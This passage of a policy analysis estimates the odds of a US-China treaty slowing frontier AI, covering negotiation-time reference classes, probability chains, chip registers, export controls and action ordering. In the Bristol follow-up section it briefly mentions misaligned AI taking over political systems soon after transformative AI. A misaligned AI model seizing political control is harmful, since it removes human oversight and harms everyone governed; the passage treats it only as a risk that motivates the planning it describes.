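Guest reached both figures by weighing considerations in his head. For the 60 per cent, he weighed a widely recognised danger against distrust of China, the burden of inspections and lost training runs, and the American wish to avoid commitments. The 70 per cent is higher because Washington would by then have accepted the idea of a deal, though the two sides might still fail to agree on verification. He looked for data on how often proposed agreements between countries come about, and was more than 90 per cent confident that nobody had published a good dataset.

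The forecast is now dated. Its 60 per cent figure is probably the most dated part, because it is based on the assumption that Washington first works out a position with its allies. A new forecast should start from talks between the two powers alone.

Guest had more evidence on how long negotiations take. He averaged across five groups of past agreements, called reference classes, and gave more weight to the groups he thought more relevant.

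| Reference class | Weight | Mean duration in years | Weight × duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia | 10% | 3.4 | 0.34 |
| First agreements to cover key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 | 0.78 |
| Richer countries' safeguards agreements with the IAEA | 20% | 9.4 | 1.88 |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 | 0.58 |
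| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 | 0.96 |
| Weighted average | 100% | | 4.54 |

Without the safeguards agreements, and with the other weights scaled up to total 100 per cent, the average falls from about 4.5 years to 3.3. Guest also measured these agreements differently, counting from the day a country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the day its safeguards agreement came into force, whereas for the other classes he counted to signature. The two multilateral classes together carry half the weight, but they come from a single dataset and one is a subset of the other, so the table's five rows contain less independent evidence than five separate samples would.

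All five classes also consist of agreements that governments eventually made, so they show how long successful negotiations last but not how often negotiations fail. This suits Guest's definition, in which serious negotiators would succeed if they had enough time, but it means the 40 per cent figure has to account for the whole risk of failure.

Guest then shortened his estimate to about four years from awareness to signature, with a 90 per cent interval of two to eight, because he expected frightened leaders to move faster than most past negotiators. He didn't shorten it further, partly because governments might stall on purpose while they learned which safety measures work.

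### The Bristol follow-up

Guest left open whether there would be enough time. A follow-up by the Bristol AI Safety Centre tried to answer that, and also estimated how likely awareness was, considering only policy elites. It estimated a 44 per cent chance that a risk awareness moment was already under way in the United States when it was written. For China, it gave 54 per cent in the summary and 57 per cent in the body, without explaining the difference. If the moment hadn't yet come, it gave a 60 per cent chance of one by 2026, with an interval of 48 to 72 per cent.

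The follow-up's own guess was that negotiations would take one to two years, but it deferred to Guest's four because he had done more research. It then listed three ways in which the agreement could stop being useful:

- AI could become so efficient that controlling chips no longer limits it. The report gave this a 20 to 40 per cent chance of happening before the other two.
- Misaligned AI could take over political systems, probably within a year of the arrival of transformative AI.
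- The world economy could become so dependent on AI that governments couldn't restrict it without great damage. The report gave this a 60 to 80 per cent chance, about two years before transformative AI.

It concluded that there is "at least a 40% chance" of enough time. The chance of an agreement is a separate question, since governments could have enough time and still not reach one. The figure is a judgement rather than the product of the numbers before it. It rests on doubt that transformative AI is close and on a review of forecasts whose middle estimate was 2045, so readers who think the deadline is a few years away have reason not to use it.

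The date for the forecast of awareness by 2026 has arrived, and it is hard to say whether the forecast came true. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) says concern about catastrophic risk has put AI at the top of the agenda for the two leaders' September meeting. Center also thinks China's leaders now speak about safety a little more openly than in 2024. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, from November, a member of Congress calls for a pause and a ban on superintelligence, while Donald Trump calls the technology "almost completely good" and rejects "globalist regulation".

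Some policymakers have clearly had their risk awareness moment, but the American president, who would have to negotiate, apparently hasn't. For a new forecast, 60 per cent seems high for awareness among decision-makers. The calculation below uses it only to show how the arithmetic works.

### A worked example

The chance of signing in time depends on the negotiating time and on the window, the number of years between awareness and the point of no return. Suppose the negotiating time follows a lognormal distribution, in which taking twice as long as the middle estimate is as likely as taking half as long. Guest says he pictured roughly this shape. With a middle estimate of four years and a 90 per cent interval of two to eight, the chance of signing within w years is

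Φ(ln(w/4) / 0.42)

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The 0.42 is ln 2 divided by 1.645, since 90 per cent of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its middle.

The formula gives Φ(−0.68), or about 25 per cent, for a three-year window and about 70 per cent for a five-year window. If the window stays at three years but preparation cuts the middle estimate to two years, it gives about 83 per cent. Each figure is then multiplied by Guest's 40 per cent probability of serious negotiation.

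| Case | Signed in time, given serious negotiation | Signed in time, given awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Three-year window | 25% | 10% |
| Five-year window | 70% | 28% |
| Three-year window, half the negotiating time | 83% | 33% |

Delaying the deadline by two years and halving the negotiating time each roughly triple the odds. The formula contains only the ratio of the window to the negotiating time, so halving the negotiating time raises the odds exactly as much as doubling the window. If the window is three years, that is equivalent to adding three more. If the window is already ten years, it is equivalent to adding ten more, but the odds rise little because the talks would probably have finished anyway.

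Halving the time is ambitious. Preparation can shorten the drafting and settle technical disputes in advance, but it can't do much about a government that hesitates. If preparation cut the middle estimate only from four years to three, the chance given awareness would be 20 per cent, and delaying the deadline by two years would help more. But a delay may be harder to get, since slowing AI development is much of what the agreement is for.

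Guest defines his intervals as the range in which he expects his own estimate would end up after more research, but the example treats his interval as a forecast of how long negotiations will take. The range of actual durations should be wider. If it ran from one to 16 years, the chances in the last column would be about 15, 24 and 27 per cent, so both improvements would still help, but by much less.

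To complete the chain, the planner needs numbers for awareness and effectiveness. Guest thought there was about a 70 per cent chance that, within six months of being signed, the agreement would be fully in force or countries would informally follow most of it. He said two months of thought might move this estimate to anywhere between 40 and 80 per cent. The Bristol AI Safety Centre gave a 75 per cent chance that an independent body which did its job properly could significantly delay transformative AI. Multiplying the two estimates gives about 50 per cent, which is generous because the second estimate assumes that the body works.

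| Step | Three-year window | Five-year window | Three years, half the negotiating time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Serious negotiation | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Signature in time | 25% | 70% | 83% |
| Effectiveness | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Whole chain | 3% | 8% | 10% |

Even these totals are probably too high, because an agreement takes time to start working after leaders sign it. Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and it entered into force in April 1997. The Bristol report estimated that oversight of AI would take six to twelve months to work fully, or perhaps one to three months with preparation. If it takes a year, a three-year window leaves two years for negotiation, and the chance of signing in time drops from 25 per cent to 5 per cent.

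### Replacing the invented window

The three- and five-year windows are illustrative. A planner should first decide which event closes the window, then replace these figures with current forecasts of AI progress. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, a set of questions on a website that combines many people's predictions, covers two events that could serve. In October 2025, its forecasters expected that by April 2028 AIs would write programs that can themselves program AIs. They also expected the first superintelligent AI about 32 months after a weak form of artificial general intelligence.

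Suppose awareness arrives at the end of 2026. If the window closes when AIs can write AI-programming programs, the window lasts about 1.3 years, and the chance of signing an agreement in time is below 1 per cent. Halving the negotiating time raises that chance to about 15 per cent. If the weak form of general intelligence arrives in April 2028 and the window stays open until superintelligence, the window lasts about four years. The chance is then 50 per cent, or 95 per cent with half the negotiating time.

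A planner who weights the two dates equally should average the probabilities, which gives about 25 per cent. Averaging the windows first and then applying the formula gives about 17 per cent, which is wrong. The planner should also update as newer forecasts appear, because a year-old estimate of AI progress can be off by as much as the full length of a short window.

### Newer forecasts and markets

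Metaculus also asks directly about a treaty that "controls or monitors AI development". *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) requires both countries to be parties to one, while *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* requires only that both have signed.

| What must happen | Forecast from | Before 2030 | Before 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
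| Both are parties | October 2024, Metaculus | 20% | 30% |
| Both are parties | July 2025, Metaculus | 19% | 30% |
| Both are parties | October 2025, Metaculus | 16% | 25% |
| Both have signed | January 2025, Metaculus | 35% | 59% |
| Both have signed | October 2025, Metaculus | 26% | 40% |

In October 2025, the forecast chance of becoming parties was about five-eighths of the chance of signing, for both dates. One would expect some gap if American presidents can sign treaties that the Senate doesn't approve. But part of the gap may be noise, because only about two dozen people had answered each question, and they weren't necessarily the same people.

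These numbers are higher than the 6 per cent chance of signature within three years that the worked chain gives before counting effectiveness (0.6 × 0.4 × 0.25). Much of the difference arises because the estimates are for different events. A treaty that only required the two countries to report their largest training runs could count as one that "monitors" development, whereas CHARTS would ban some of those runs and impose inspections.

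Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)*, where people bet with play money, covers something closer to CHARTS. In March 2026, the price implied a 6 per cent chance of an agreement before 2027 that includes the United States and China and restricts frontier AI research to reduce extinction risk. Three days earlier, it had implied 9 per cent, but so few people were betting that one or two trades could have caused the change. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* points out that markets become more accurate with more bettors, in theory and in practice. This price therefore deserves little weight.

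A forecast also depends on how the question defines a treaty. Another Manifold question, on whether there would be any AI treaty in 2026, requires a legally binding text signed by at least three countries. A pact between only the United States and China wouldn't count, although it might be the most important one.

One advantage of asking about smaller steps is that forecasters find out sooner whether they were right. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) describes asking Metaculus's professional forecasters how likely various confidence-building measures were to succeed between nuclear powers, starting with the United States and China. A forecaster with a good record on such measures deserves more trust when predicting a treaty than one with no record.

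### Steps that depend on one another

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is correct only if each one is estimated assuming the earlier steps have happened. People often estimate each step on its own instead, which can make the result too high or too low.

Treating awareness in the United States and awareness in China as independent can make the estimate too low. The Bristol figures put the chance at 44 per cent for the United States and 57 per cent for China, so if the two were independent, the chance of awareness in both would be 25 per cent. But they could share a cause, and Guest was around 70 per cent confident that a risk awareness moment among American elites would lead to one in China within a year, which gives about 31 per cent (0.44 × 0.70).

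A shared cause has a larger effect on the odds of an agreement when more steps have to succeed. Suppose relations between the two powers are equally likely to be good or bad, and each of three steps has a 90 per cent chance of success if relations are good and 30 per cent if they are bad. Each step's average chance is 60 per cent, and multiplying the three averages gives 22 per cent. The true figure is 38 per cent (half of 0.9^3 plus half of 0.3^3), because all three steps tend to succeed together when relations are good.

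Dependence can also make the total too high. A campaign might raise the chance of awareness from 60 to 80 per cent, but also set off a crash programme. If that shortened the window from three years to two, the combined chance of awareness, serious negotiation and signature in time would fall from 6 per cent to 1.6 per cent. Guest likewise argues that earlier awareness doesn't help if it brings the deadline forward by as much.

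Forecasters can fix this by describing the world in which the earlier steps have happened, including how they happened and how much time is left, before estimating the next step. If that is too hard, they can estimate the whole chain separately for a few scenarios and then average the results. In a workshop on AI policy, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute used four scenarios for 2030, which differed in how fast AI takes off and whether companies and countries cooperate or compete. Both factors affect nearly every step towards an agreement.

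### Routes the chain leaves out

A chain gives the probability of one route to an outcome, which can be much lower than the probability of the outcome itself. Guest's 40 per cent covers agreements that begin with an informal understanding among the United States and its allies. He didn't add the chance that the United States and China would settle everything between themselves.

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the AI risk company Gladstone AI, describe a route that skips most of the chain. In October 2026 they discussed their published analysis, which is based on interviews with arms control negotiators, in Liron Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*. They think a treaty has no chance because the Senate would have to ratify it. They instead expect an AI incident that kills people, after which Trump would meet Xi Jinping directly and negotiate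 a slowdown. In the Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*, Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, also expects little from ordinary diplomacy beyond a statement of principles, and says concrete steps "might also need some accident or crisis".

Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 30 per cent chance of such an incident within three years, and a 20 per cent chance that the leaders then agree to stop in time. The emergency route would have a 6 per cent chance, the same as signature in the worked chain. If the two routes were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be nearly 12 per cent. But the same incident would also create awareness for the slower negotiation, so the routes overlap and the total is probably a little lower.

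The emergency route is faster, but it may be less likely to produce an effective agreement. Jeremie Harris says the technology to confidently verify a Chinese slowdown doesn't exist yet. A planner who adds this route therefore needs a separate estimate of its effectiveness, instead of reusing the 50 per cent from a negotiated text.

To catch omissions, planners can draw the whole tree and reserve some probability for routes nobody has thought of. They can then compare the total with a forecast of the outcome itself, such as the Metaculus questions. A large difference that the definitions can't explain suggests a missing branch or a step whose probability is too low. They can also redo the calculation with fewer steps, because a forecaster who never goes above 90 per cent for any step will get at most 35 per cent from ten steps and 73 per cent from three for the same outcome.

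### Invented precision

The Bristol report got figures such as 44 per cent by assigning weights to a short list of considerations, so they are less precise than they look. The three-point discrepancy for China is therefore harmless, since nobody can tell a 54 per cent chance of awareness from a 57 per cent one.

Multiplying the estimates compounds their uncertainty. Suppose the probability of awareness could reasonably be anywhere from 50 to 70 per cent, serious negotiation from 25 to 55, signature in time from 5 to 70, and effectiveness from 25 to 75. The combined probability then ranges from about 0.2 to about 20 per cent. The extremes are unlikely, because all four estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction, but a planner who reports only "3 per cent" hides a hundredfold range. Signature in time contributes more to that range than any other step, mostly because we don't know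 when the window closes.

Planners can guard against this by giving ranges, rounding the result and saying how much the estimate might change with more thought, as Guest does. They should also replace vague events with observable ones. For example, "a risk awareness moment among policy elites" could become "an American president or a Chinese leader publicly proposes a binding limit on AI training". That event is narrower than Guest's, but two forecasters could agree on whether it had happened.

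The conclusions that hold up are mostly comparative. Preparation matters more when time is short across a wide range of inputs, but the estimated odds are too imprecise for a decision to depend on whether they are 3 per cent or 6.

### A likelier agreement that does less

The last error is to try to get an agreement signed without considering whether it would be effective. Suppose a strict draft has a 10 per cent chance of being signed and, if signed, a 60 per cent chance of being effective. A weaker draft has a 30 per cent chance of being signed and, if signed, a 10 per cent chance of being effective. Weakening the draft triples the chance of an agreement but halves the chance of an effective one, from 6 per cent to 3 per cent.

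Recent diplomacy between the United States and China shows that governments can cooperate on AI safety without limiting what anyone may build. In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, and on the same day Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Before the leaders' November meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share methods of testing models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, judges that the summit may be remembered as a fatal blunder, in which both governments and the industry chose ceremony over action.

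That judgement may be too harsh, because a weak agreement can lead to a stronger one, as the general convention on the ozone layer did. In the example above, the diluted draft produces an ineffective agreement 27 per cent of the time. If at least one in nine of those agreements led to an effective one before the point of no return, the diluted draft would do at least as well as the strict one, assuming a failed attempt at the strict draft led nowhere. If the ineffective agreements instead used up leaders' attention or persuaded the public that the problem was solved, the diluted draft would do worse than its 3 per cent suggests.

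Planners should therefore judge a proposal by its effect on the whole product, including effectiveness. They can write down the minimum terms before negotiations start, when nobody needs a success to announce. For any text that falls short of those terms, they should estimate separately whether it makes an effective agreement more or less likely later, and name the next step it is supposed to make possible. An incident channel passes this test if officials use it to investigate accidents together and learn to trust each other's evidence, but fails if neither government ever sends an alert through it.

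## Choosing and ordering present-day actions

Nobody in particular is responsible for meeting a condition such as "officials can locate AI chips", so the planner turns each unmet condition into an action by naming an actor with the power to help meet it, a step that actor can take, a deadline, and a sign that the step worked.

The table does this for five conditions. It assumes that the planner starts at the end of 2026 and wants the United States and China to be able to sign an agreement in June 2029. The dates are illustrative.

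| Unmet condition | Actor | Step | Needed by | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American leaders understand the risk | Leaders of both houses of Congress | Set up a joint committee on advanced AI | June 2027 | Members of both parties question companies about unreleased systems and get answers |
| A text is ready | Lawyers and researchers in both countries | Draft an agreement in parts that governments can adopt separately | December 2027 | Officials in both governments send back comments |
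| Officials can locate chips | Congress | Pass a duty to report large clusters | December 2027 | Owners' reports match sellers' records |
| Inspectors can tell whether a data centre is training models | A research agency such as DARPA | Pay for equipment that prevents training, and test it | June 2028 | Hired attackers fail to train a model on the altered machines |
| Each side trusts the other's measurements | American and Chinese technical institutes | Check one harmless training run in each country | December 2028 | Both sides report the same amount of compute, within an agreed margin |

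Marsh proposes the committee and the equipment in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the forecasting group AI Futures. Marsh wants a small committee from both houses, perhaps for two years, with its own staff and the power to summon company heads and hear confidential evidence. The existing committees are too large and busy, and few of their members know the subject.

The equipment would let a data centre run finished models from an approved list but not train new ones. Companies could then keep earning money from their chips under an agreement, so they would have less reason to lobby against it. Marsh thinks fitting and checking the equipment would take a few thousand vetted installers and auditors. Nobody can train that many people in the weeks after a crisis, so the training has to start early, even though governments would not use the workforce until later.

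Planners most often go wrong in the "actor" column, for example by writing "the international community," which can't pass a law or hire an inspector. The last column keeps them from counting activity as progress, since a committee can hold ten hearings without learning anything that wasn't already in the news.

### From locating chips back to a reporting law

The third row of the table is the end of a longer branch. Each date in the branch comes from subtracting the time the later steps take.

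1. **June 2029.** The United States and China sign. Each has to believe that the other's list of chips is nearly complete.
2. **January to June 2029.** They test the lists. Each picks sites from the other's list at random, visits them and counts the chips.
3. **December 2028.** Each country has a list to show.
4. **December 2027.** American owners and sellers come under a legal duty to report. Scher and Thiergart's estimate that a chip register could be ready in less than a year sets this date.
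5. **Spring 2027.** A member of Congress introduces the bill, early enough to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress usually passes in December.
6. **February 2027.** A lawyer and a chip engineer finish a draft that defines which chips count and who must report them.

Two people could start on the last item now. Congress can't supply the matching branch that China needs, so the American law is necessary to the plan but not sufficient.

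A workable bill could be short. Anyone who owns a cluster equivalent to 100 or more of Nvidia's H100 chips would report the number of chips, their model and serial numbers, and their address, and sellers would report every sale. At about $30,000 a chip, such a cluster costs around $3 million, so the rule wouldn't affect hobbyists. The bill would need strict confidentiality and fines for false reports. It would eventually need a clause that lets the government show the list to foreign inspectors, but that clause could keep the bill from passing in 2027. The sponsors could leave it out and add it when an agreement is close, provided the agency collects the data in a form that inspectors could use.

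Scher and colleagues give a timetable for registering clusters of different sizes under their agreement, and it shows how a planner can derive a deadline instead of guessing one.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP at full speed | Deadline to register |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

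Each deadline falls at about the time a cluster of that size could finish a prohibited training run. Real runs take longer, perhaps two and a half times as long, which leaves some margin. For clusters just above 16 chips, the timetable allows more than the 120 days that the draft agreement gives members. A national law that comes years before any limit can allow even more time, but it should still start with the largest clusters, because they are the most dangerous and the easiest to find.

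The sign of success also depends on the limit the register is meant to support. About 80 hidden chips could do 10^24 FLOP in a year, and about 8,000 could do 10^26. Suppose sellers' records show 5 million chips in the country. To support a limit of 10^24 FLOP, owners' reports would have to account for all but 0.0016 per cent of them, which no register will achieve. For a limit of 10^26 FLOP, the gap could be as large as 0.16 per cent, which is demanding but conceivable if every chip has a serial number. If the first year of reports leaves 2 per cent of chips unaccounted for, the planner learns that this branch needs help from informants and inspectors, or that the treaty needs a higher limit.

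The executive branch could start sooner. Marsh thinks the government could probably compile a detailed account of American chips under Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which allows it to demand information from companies. He also wants intelligence agencies to look for chips abroad. President Biden used the same act in 2023 to order companies to report clusters able to perform 10^20 operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Most of the act also lapses unless Congress periodically renews it.

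LawAI, a legal research institute, reaches a similar view in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. It says existing powers might achieve some of the goals of a system for tracking and licensing advanced models and hardware, but a robust system would almost certainly need new legislation. The sensible course is to pursue both an executive order and a law. The order could produce a first list about a year earlier, which matters a great deal if the window for an agreement closes in 2028. The law would keep the list going under the next president.

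### What people in the field say they would fund

One way to choose among several such branches is to ask people who know the field. The largest survey to do this is Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, which Open Philanthropy commissioned. In October and November 2022, the researchers sent it to 229 people they had reason to think were knowledgeable, and 107 replied.

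The survey had five questions. The first three asked respondents for their theory of victory, how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 intermediate goals, and what other goals they would add. The last two asked about the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI and when transformative AI would arrive. To show how specific a goal should be, the survey gave two examples from global health and development: better or cheaper malaria vaccines, and higher literacy rates in Sub-Saharan Africa.

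Rethink Priorities announced the survey without its results, so the announcement contains no ranking of the 53 goals, no measure of how far respondents disagreed and no count of their theories of victory. The researchers put a summary in a shared folder, which they first opened on request and later to anyone with the link, and asked readers to follow a policy on sharing its contents. One purpose of such a survey is to let people who work separately see where they agree, and restricting the results makes that harder.

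The survey is now dated. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, as the survey period ended, and opinions about what governments might accept changed quickly. For example, two years after complaining that he could name few clearly useful intermediate goals, Muehlhauser (2023) tentatively proposed a dozen for the United States in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*. They included tracking and licensing large compute clusters, security features on advanced chips, and strict information security for the most advanced models.

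In a later study, *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 51 experts from companies, universities and civil society whether AI companies should adopt each of 50 safety and governance practices. A majority said yes to all but one. This is useful to a regulator who wants to know whether outside audits or tests for dangerous abilities are controversial among experts. It is less useful for deciding what to do first, because respondents didn't have to choose between practices. Asking them to divide a fixed budget would reveal more about their priorities.

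*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 people in AI safety. A handful of them objected to the project itself because they thought the field already spent too much time on theories of impact. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) used a two-round Delphi study to ask European policymakers, researchers and campaigners about the future of AI governance. In a Delphi study, the same experts normally answer again after seeing a summary of the first round, so that the organisers can separate real disagreement from misunderstanding. The method would be a good way to repeat the 2022 survey. Dickens's *AI safety landscape and strategic gap*, written for Rethink Priorities, is a rapid single-author review of 34 areas of work and 77 organisations.

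Surveys cannot replace working backwards, because respondents mostly judge the goals they are given. A chip-reporting law might get a middling score because few respondents have considered what depends on it.

### Actions that suit several end states

Planners can also look for robust actions, those worth taking under several end states or forecasts. Delaney and colleagues judged policy objectives against their nine strategic visions and found some desirable under almost all of them, such as better cybersecurity at AI companies. Theft of a trained model would undermine a moratorium, a national lead or careful commercial development. The value of other objectives depends on the vision. A larger American lead over China helps a plan in which the United States dominates AI, but is less useful and may do harm in one that preserves a balance of power.

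Marsh similarly compares four plans. In Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow down. In Plan B, the American government builds a lead of at least a year, uses that time for alignment research, and sabotages rivals who won't cooperate. In Plan C, a somewhat cautious company leads and tries to gain time for safety, and in Plan D, companies race. Marsh considers A much safer than B, and B safer than C or D, but thinks A is the least likely. He recommends the chip register because it makes A easier and, in his view, does little harm under the other three.

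Marsh, however, doubts that the strictest security, strong enough to keep out foreign governments, is good under every plan. It would prevent theft, but it would also hide progress from outsiders, and a company might then build far more capable systems in secret. It could also weaken restraint, since a developer has less reason to push ahead if it expects rivals to steal its models soon. This is compatible with the claim by Delaney and colleagues that better cybersecurity is desirable under almost all visions. But it suggests that governments should ask companies for more reporting when they ask for stronger security.

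Robust actions are seldom harmless, and the register carries risks too. A president could use it to find all the computing power in the country, and a thief who stole it would have a list of targets. These risks are manageable if the agency that keeps the register has no power to seize anything and stores addresses separately from quantities.

Robust actions aren't always the best ones. Suppose a robust action is worth 3 whatever happens, while a campaign for a moratorium is worth 10 if a moratorium is the right end state and −1 if it isn't. If p is the chance that a moratorium is right, the campaign's expected value is 10p − (1 − p), or 11p − 1, which exceeds 3 when p is above about 36 per cent. A planner can therefore do better by committing to an end state that is probably wrong, provided the action is valuable enough if the end state turns out to be right.

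Some plans also need a minimum number of people. In 2023, Oliver Guest guessed that a push for his proposed CHARTS agreement would need 20 to 30 people from a field of about 100, and he thought it made sense only if a large part of the field joined in. If those 100 people split equally among nine visions, each would have about 11, too few for a campaign of that size. The field could sustain three to five such campaigns at most. As long as there is time to wait, people who prefer to keep every option open can fairly reply that most of the work before a campaign (research, drafting, training officials) needs no such minimum, and that doing it shows which campaign deserves the larger group.

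### Guest's list and MIRI's stages

Guest and MIRI have each published a list of things to do before an agreement is possible. Guest's 2023 list has four measures, and he says how sure he is about three of them.

| Measure | Guest's view | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Develop, test and introduce ways to monitor how people use compute | Extremely valuable, because CHARTS can't work without them | 80 per cent confident that it would still be a high priority after a month's thought |
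| Build agreement among technical experts in different countries about misaligned AI | Good if they avoid spreading dangerous knowledge or excitement about powerful AI; about 80 per cent likely that several people should spend some time on it | Could fall to 40 per cent |
| Improve US-Chinese relations through unofficial dialogues on other subjects | Worth doing, but by people who don't work on AI governance | 80 per cent confident of much the same view after a month |
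| Build trust through smaller commitments, for example on autonomous weapons | Some would help, but he hadn't worked out which | None given |

He also suggested having the equivalent of about eight people, with a range of four to twelve, work full time on international safety agreements over the next two years, not counting technical work on compute monitoring. They would study strategy, write concrete proposals and watch for an opening. They wouldn't yet press governments to sign anything unless an exceptional opportunity arose, such as world leaders expressing serious interest in AI safety agreements. In that case he would want 20 to 30 people.

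Scher and colleagues give a longer, unranked list of actions, mostly for governments. To prepare for an agreement, governments would learn where AI chips are, study smuggling routes, develop chips whose location and workload can be verified, and set up hotlines between American and Chinese officials. They would also share the locations of large data centres and avoid building secret ones. To build capacity, they would train specialists in monitoring and evaluation and pay for trial verification projects that use satellite images and public information. At home, the United States would put one White House body in charge of AI strategy, create a team to assess models, and arrange for companies to tell key officials in confidence about important advances.

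The list leads into six stages.

1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration. They promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or elections, and both countries begin tracking chips.
2. Officials set up secure channels. Each year the two countries tell each other in confidence about their most consequential systems, including the hardware and the data centres but not the weights or algorithms. They also announce very large training runs in advance.
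3. They negotiate limits and test ways to check how chips are used.
4. The agreement takes effect.
5. The world uses the time to work on alignment, economic disruption, misuse and concentrated power.
6. Developers build superintelligence safely.

Scher and colleagues call this a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation, and they give no dates, so it would be unfair to treat it as a schedule. Even so, the stages have to overlap. If the first three ran in sequence and took one or two years each, governments would sign three to six years after the first declaration, and six years is probably too late for anyone who shares MIRI's fears. The third stage's trials of chip checking don't depend on the second stage's annual disclosures, and engineers could start both now.

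Both plans put monitoring compute first, but they address different audiences. Guest was advising a group of about 100 people on how to spend their working hours, so he could leave general diplomacy to others. MIRI's list is for governments, which already have diplomats and lose little by using them. The plans also differ on when to ask for the whole agreement. Guest would have kept most people on preparation, while Scher and colleagues published a complete draft to give people working on AI governance a target.

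Guest's numbers need revising because he expected the field to grow and wrote before American and Chinese leaders discussed AI incidents at a summit. That summit comes close to his idea of an exceptional opportunity, though neither leader offered to limit development. Under his rule, some people who were doing research in 2023 should now be talking to officials.

### What to do first

Some steps lose value with every month of delay, and those should come first. Chip tracking is the clearest case. Suppose Nvidia sells 4 million data-centre processors a year, about as many as in 2023, and a register misses 1 per cent of the chips it tracks from the factory but 10 per cent of those bought before it existed. Each year of delay then adds about 360,000 untraced chips (4 million × 9 per cent). A second reason to hurry, according to Marsh, is that outsiders will find it harder to count China's chips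 as China makes more of its own. A treaty text can wait a little longer because lawyers can rewrite it in weeks.

The next steps are those that are useful even if no treaty follows. A chip register helps officials catch smugglers and investigate an accident. Staff who can assess models are useful to any government that regulates AI. The objection to starting with these steps is that they may be popular because they commit nobody to a limit. Supporters of a halt reasonably fear that officials will take them and go no further.

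### Steps that work against each other

Export controls are the hardest case because they help one plan and hurt another. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies may be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they act now against evasion of chip controls and against Chinese companies that train models on the outputs of American models. It says the lead would also help efforts to engage Chinese experts on AI safety. Other supporters of a lead say that a country has more reason to negotiate if it expects to lose a race.

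Marsh accepts that this could happen but isn't sure that it would. The argument depends on what each country expects to get if talks fail. Suppose a deal is worth 10 to the two countries together, and each expects 3 from racing. Signing leaves an extra 4 to share, so both can gain. If a larger US lead raises what the United States expects from racing by 1 and lowers what China expects by 1, there is still an extra 4 to share, but China has to accept a smaller part of the 10. A larger lead may also make racing look safer to the United States, though. If the United States comes to expect 9 from racing and China expects 1, a deal offers nothing extra to share, so they don't sign one. Controls are therefore most useful when the United States wants an agreement and China is stalling, and least useful when the United States is reluctant.

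Export controls also damage the chip register by creating a market for smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even the lower figure is more than a thousand times the number needed for a hidden run of 10^24 FLOP within a year. Marsh prefers a compromise in which the United States allows exports of chips that carry suitable verification technology. Chinese buyers would get hardware that a future inspectorate could locate. Beijing may refuse chips that report to an American server, so both sides would have to be able to examine the technology.

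Preparing for sabotage is riskier. It might strengthen the American position, but Marsh warns that it could also lead China to harden its data centres or attack first. A planner who wants a treaty should leave this until other steps have failed, because a government can start preparing later but can't easily undo the effect on a rival once it has started.

### Asking for too much, or too little

If campaigners ask for a halt before officials take the danger seriously, officials may stop listening to them. Guest says some people in AI governance think the *Slaughterbots* campaign, which warned of killer drones in a 2017 film, damaged the field's credibility because some American officials found it sensationalist. This is second-hand evidence about one campaign.

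Advocates of a halt answer that modest requests can also mislead. If experts who think AI could kill everyone ask only for a reporting form, officials will conclude that the experts aren't very worried. The advocates can also point to the Baruch Plan, an extreme idea that became American policy within a year of Hiroshima. Both sides can vary their wording by audience. A researcher can say publicly that the end state is a halt while asking a committee for a chip register, and should tell the committee about the larger aim if it asks, since it will find out anyway.

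The opposite mistake is to take small steps that never reach the long-run goal. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and still has no inspectors. Its members have strengthened it mainly by agreeing on non-binding measures at conferences every five years, and each measure looked like progress at the time. The Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme in breach of the treaty, and talks on an inspection system collapsed in 2001.

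People who favour small steps reply that nobody was offering a stronger biological weapons treaty in the meantime, and that the ozone convention of 1985 did lead to binding cuts two years later. They are right that a weak first step can lead to stronger ones, and writing the next step into the first makes that more likely. A reporting law could start with clusters of 1,000 chips and lower the threshold to 100 after a year unless Congress votes to stop the change. A first US-Chinese deal could follow Marsh's suggestion of openness about AI progress and checks on each other's large data centres, and set a date by which inspectors must have visited the first site. If that date passes without a visit, both governments and their advisers will know that this branch has stalled while there may still be time to try another.

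## Checking the steps against the diplomatic record

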